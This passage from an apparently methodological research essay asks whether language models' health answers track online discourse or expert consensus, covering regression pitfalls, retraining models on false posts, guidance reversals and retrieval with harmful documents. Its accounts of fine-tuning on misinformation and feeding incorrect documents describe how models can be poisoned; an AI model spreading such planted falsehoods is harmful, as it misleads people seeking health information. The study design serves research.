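| Rejected by experts, 60% support online | 17% | 17% |
| Accepted by experts, 40% support online | 88% | 13% |

Models A and B give identical answers on debunked claims, but A mostly follows the experts, while B rejects nearly everything, including treatments that work. The weak correlation that Jia and colleagues found between support ratios and answers is therefore evidence only about b. Even a much stronger correlation on their twelve claims could not have shown that discourse outweighs consensus.

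### What could bias the result

**Expert text within discourse.** Suppose 1,000 documents take a side on a claim. Journals and health agencies wrote 300, all rejecting it, and other people wrote 700, of which 420 support it. The support ratio is 42%, so the claim doesn't count as divergent, but the ratio would be 60% without the expert documents. A model that rejects the claim could be following the overall majority or giving extra weight to the experts. Researchers should calculate the ratio both ways and enter the non-expert ratio in the regression. This won't fully remove expert influence, because news sites and blogs also repeat guidelines.

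**Errors in labeling stances.** Random errors in the support ratio make b look smaller than it is. In the simplest case:

measured b = true b × variance of true ratios / (variance of true ratios + variance of errors)

If the true support ratios have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10, a true b of 0.20 is estimated as 0.16. When the support ratio and the expert position are correlated, some of the missing influence is attributed to c instead. Errors in counting online text therefore bias the test toward the consensus hypothesis.

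Labeling errors can also create an effect that isn't there. If one language model labels both the documents and the answers, and consistently mislabels a claim in the same way, the ratio and the endorsement rate will rise together. Amirshahi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label answers, partly to avoid having the same family of models write and grade them. An OpenAI model labeled the answers again, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.90 for questions about COVID-19 and 0.82 for general health. Two models can make the same mistakes, so people should still check a sample of the labels for every claim.

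**Too few divergent claims make the estimates less precise.** Suppose a test has 100 claims, half of them accepted by experts, and ten of the 100 are divergent, split evenly between accepted and rejected. If each claim is rated either popular or unpopular online, popularity and expert position have a correlation of 0.8. The standard errors of b and c are about 1.7 times as large as they would be with 50 divergent claims. One unusual claim among the ten could also change the conclusion.

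**Repeated answers treated as independent.** Asking about the same claim 50 times gives a precise endorsement rate for that claim, but adds little information about claims in general. If m is the number of answers per claim and r is the correlation between answers about the same claim, then:

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 40 claims, 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same claim, the 2,000 answers give about as much information as 78 independent ones. It is easy to treat them all as independent by mistake. Amirshahi and colleagues report that GPT-5 was right 43.4% of the time when it read a harmful document on general health, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.0% to 50.9%. One would expect an interval of that width from 175 independent documents, but the documents concerned only 27 questions, so the true uncertainty is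 probably larger.

COVID-19 myths may have attracted both rebuttals, which would lower their support ratios, and extra post-training, which would lower their endorsement rates. That would make b positive even if the text had no effect. Amirshahi and colleagues found that GPT-5, given a harmful document and a neutral question, was right 80.2% of the time on COVID-19 but 43.4% of the time on general health, which included remedies such as duct tape for warts. They suggest that post-training focused on COVID-19. However, the harmful documents were news articles for COVID-19 and general web pages for the rest, so the COVID-19 documents may have been less persuasive.

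Comparing popular and unpopular claims within the same topic reduces this problem. A fuller regression can handle topics, wordings and repeated answers together by predicting each answer separately:

log odds of a supportive answer = a + b × support ratio + c × expert position + topic + wording + claim

The last term gives each claim its own tendency to attract supportive answers, so that 50 answers about one claim don't count as 50 claims. The coefficients now describe changes in log odds, so the researcher has to convert them back into percentages. But claims on the same topic can still differ in ways nobody has measured, and the regression only shows an association.

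### Retraining with altered text

The most direct way to show that training text affects a model's answers is to change the text and keep everything else the same. In an early example, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to different news, television and radio content. The models' answers helped predict how people with similar media habits responded to surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence.

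In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used stricter controls. They started with Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They kept the positions and total length of the altered passages the same in each version, and repeated each training run three times with different random settings.

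They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts that did not contain the false claim. Of the 36 answers from models trained on false posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs with false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, so the second run alone would have shown a much weaker effect.

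Another of their experiments shows why the control group matters. After training on false capital cities, a model's score on a broad knowledge test fell 4.39 percentage points below the original model's, but only 0.31 points below that of a model given the same amount of training on true capitals, so most of the drop came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. The same experiments also showed that direct questions can overstate how much false training changes what a model does. Eight models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but in a guessing game that relied on their answers, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

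A version for health could use invented supplements, which a model has learned nothing about. The researcher would write expert pages and popular pages about each supplement, with versions that support its benefits and versions that reject them, and train four copies of a model, one on each combination. Differences between the copies' answers would show how much each kind of source affects them. Further copies could separate the effect of the share of pages that support the supplement from the effect of their number. Alber and colleagues only added false text, which can't separate the two. If every copy were trained on 300 supporting pages, raising the number of rebuttals from 100 to 900 would lower the supporting share from 75% to 25%.

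This design would show whether online support can change a model's answers and whether expert sources can outweigh it. It would not show how much online support shapes a commercial chatbot's current answers. Text added at the end of training may have a stronger effect than text spread through it, and the altered passages made up 1.76% of the training text in the bushfire experiment, a far larger share than any single health claim has in a real corpus. Researchers can run the experiment on open models if the developers publish their training code and checkpoints. For a closed model, the company would have to run the experiment, and it should test the copies it trains both before and after post-training.

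### Before and after a change in guidance

A reversal of expert advice can also separate the two hypotheses, because the support ratio changes more slowly than the advice. A model that follows consensus should change its answer once it has learned the new guidance, while one that follows discourse should change only as fast as the support ratio does.

*Facts Fade Fast* supplies suitable claims. Its researchers found 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewers had examined more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, most often from "not enough information" to "supported" or "refuted". When asked for the current verdict, eight models gave the outdated one in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one about a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models had learned the old conclusions. In Dolma,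 the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of recent ones, which could lead models to favor old verdicts.

A stronger design compares two versions of a model, one trained before the change and one after, and uses claims with stable guidance as a control:

effect = (after − before, for changed claims) − (after − before, for unchanged claims)

Suppose endorsement of advice that experts have abandoned falls from 80% to 50%, while endorsement of still-accepted advice falls from 80% to 75%. The effect is the difference between these two changes, −25 percentage points. If the support ratio for the abandoned advice falls only from 90% to 85% over the same period, discourse alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

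The opposite case, where online text changes but the evidence does not, is also useful. For example, the CDC rewrote its page on autism and vaccines, and a model that follows consensus should give the same answer before and after the rewrite.

This design can work for commercial chatbots only if developers keep old versions available, publish the date each version's training text ends, and disclose whether post-training covered the claims in question. Without the last of these, a quick change in an answer could mean either that the model gave more weight to new expert sources or that the developer corrected that particular answer.

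### The same model with and without retrieval

Researchers can test the influence of retrieved pages without retraining the model. Zuccon and Koopman (2023), in *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, reported that ChatGPT answered 80% of 100 TREC health questions correctly on its own, but was only 63% accurate when the prompt included a web page for or against the treatment. The second figure comes from only 35 of the questions and a different prompt, so the page may not account for the whole drop. About half of the wrong answers given with a page were also wrong without one.

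Later studies separated the effects of good and bad documents. The table shows the share of correct answers to neutral questions.

| Model and questions | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 81 questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5, 27 general health questions (Amirshahi and colleagues) | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5, 22 COVID-19 questions (Amirshahi and colleagues) | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |

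The size of the effect depends partly on the instructions and on the order of the documents. Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer from the documents provided, so a model that followed instructions would answer incorrectly whenever the document was wrong. When GPT-4o received both a correct and an incorrect document, it was right 94.5% of the time with the correct one first and 81.1% with the incorrect one first.

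These experiments show that a document can change an answer, but with only one document they can't test whether the share of documents supporting a claim matters. To compare discourse with consensus, a researcher would give the model ten passages and independently vary how many support the claim and which side the expert sources take. Amirshahi and colleagues did part of this by building sets of ten passages with eight on one side and two on the other. The researcher should also randomize the order of the passages and use the prompt from a real search tool.

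The results would show how a model weighs the pages it is given, but not how it weighed its training text. A model could follow the experts when it answers without searching and the majority of pages when it searches. To test commercial chatbots, researchers would need developers to let them turn search off, supply their own passages, and see the queries and passages used for each answer.
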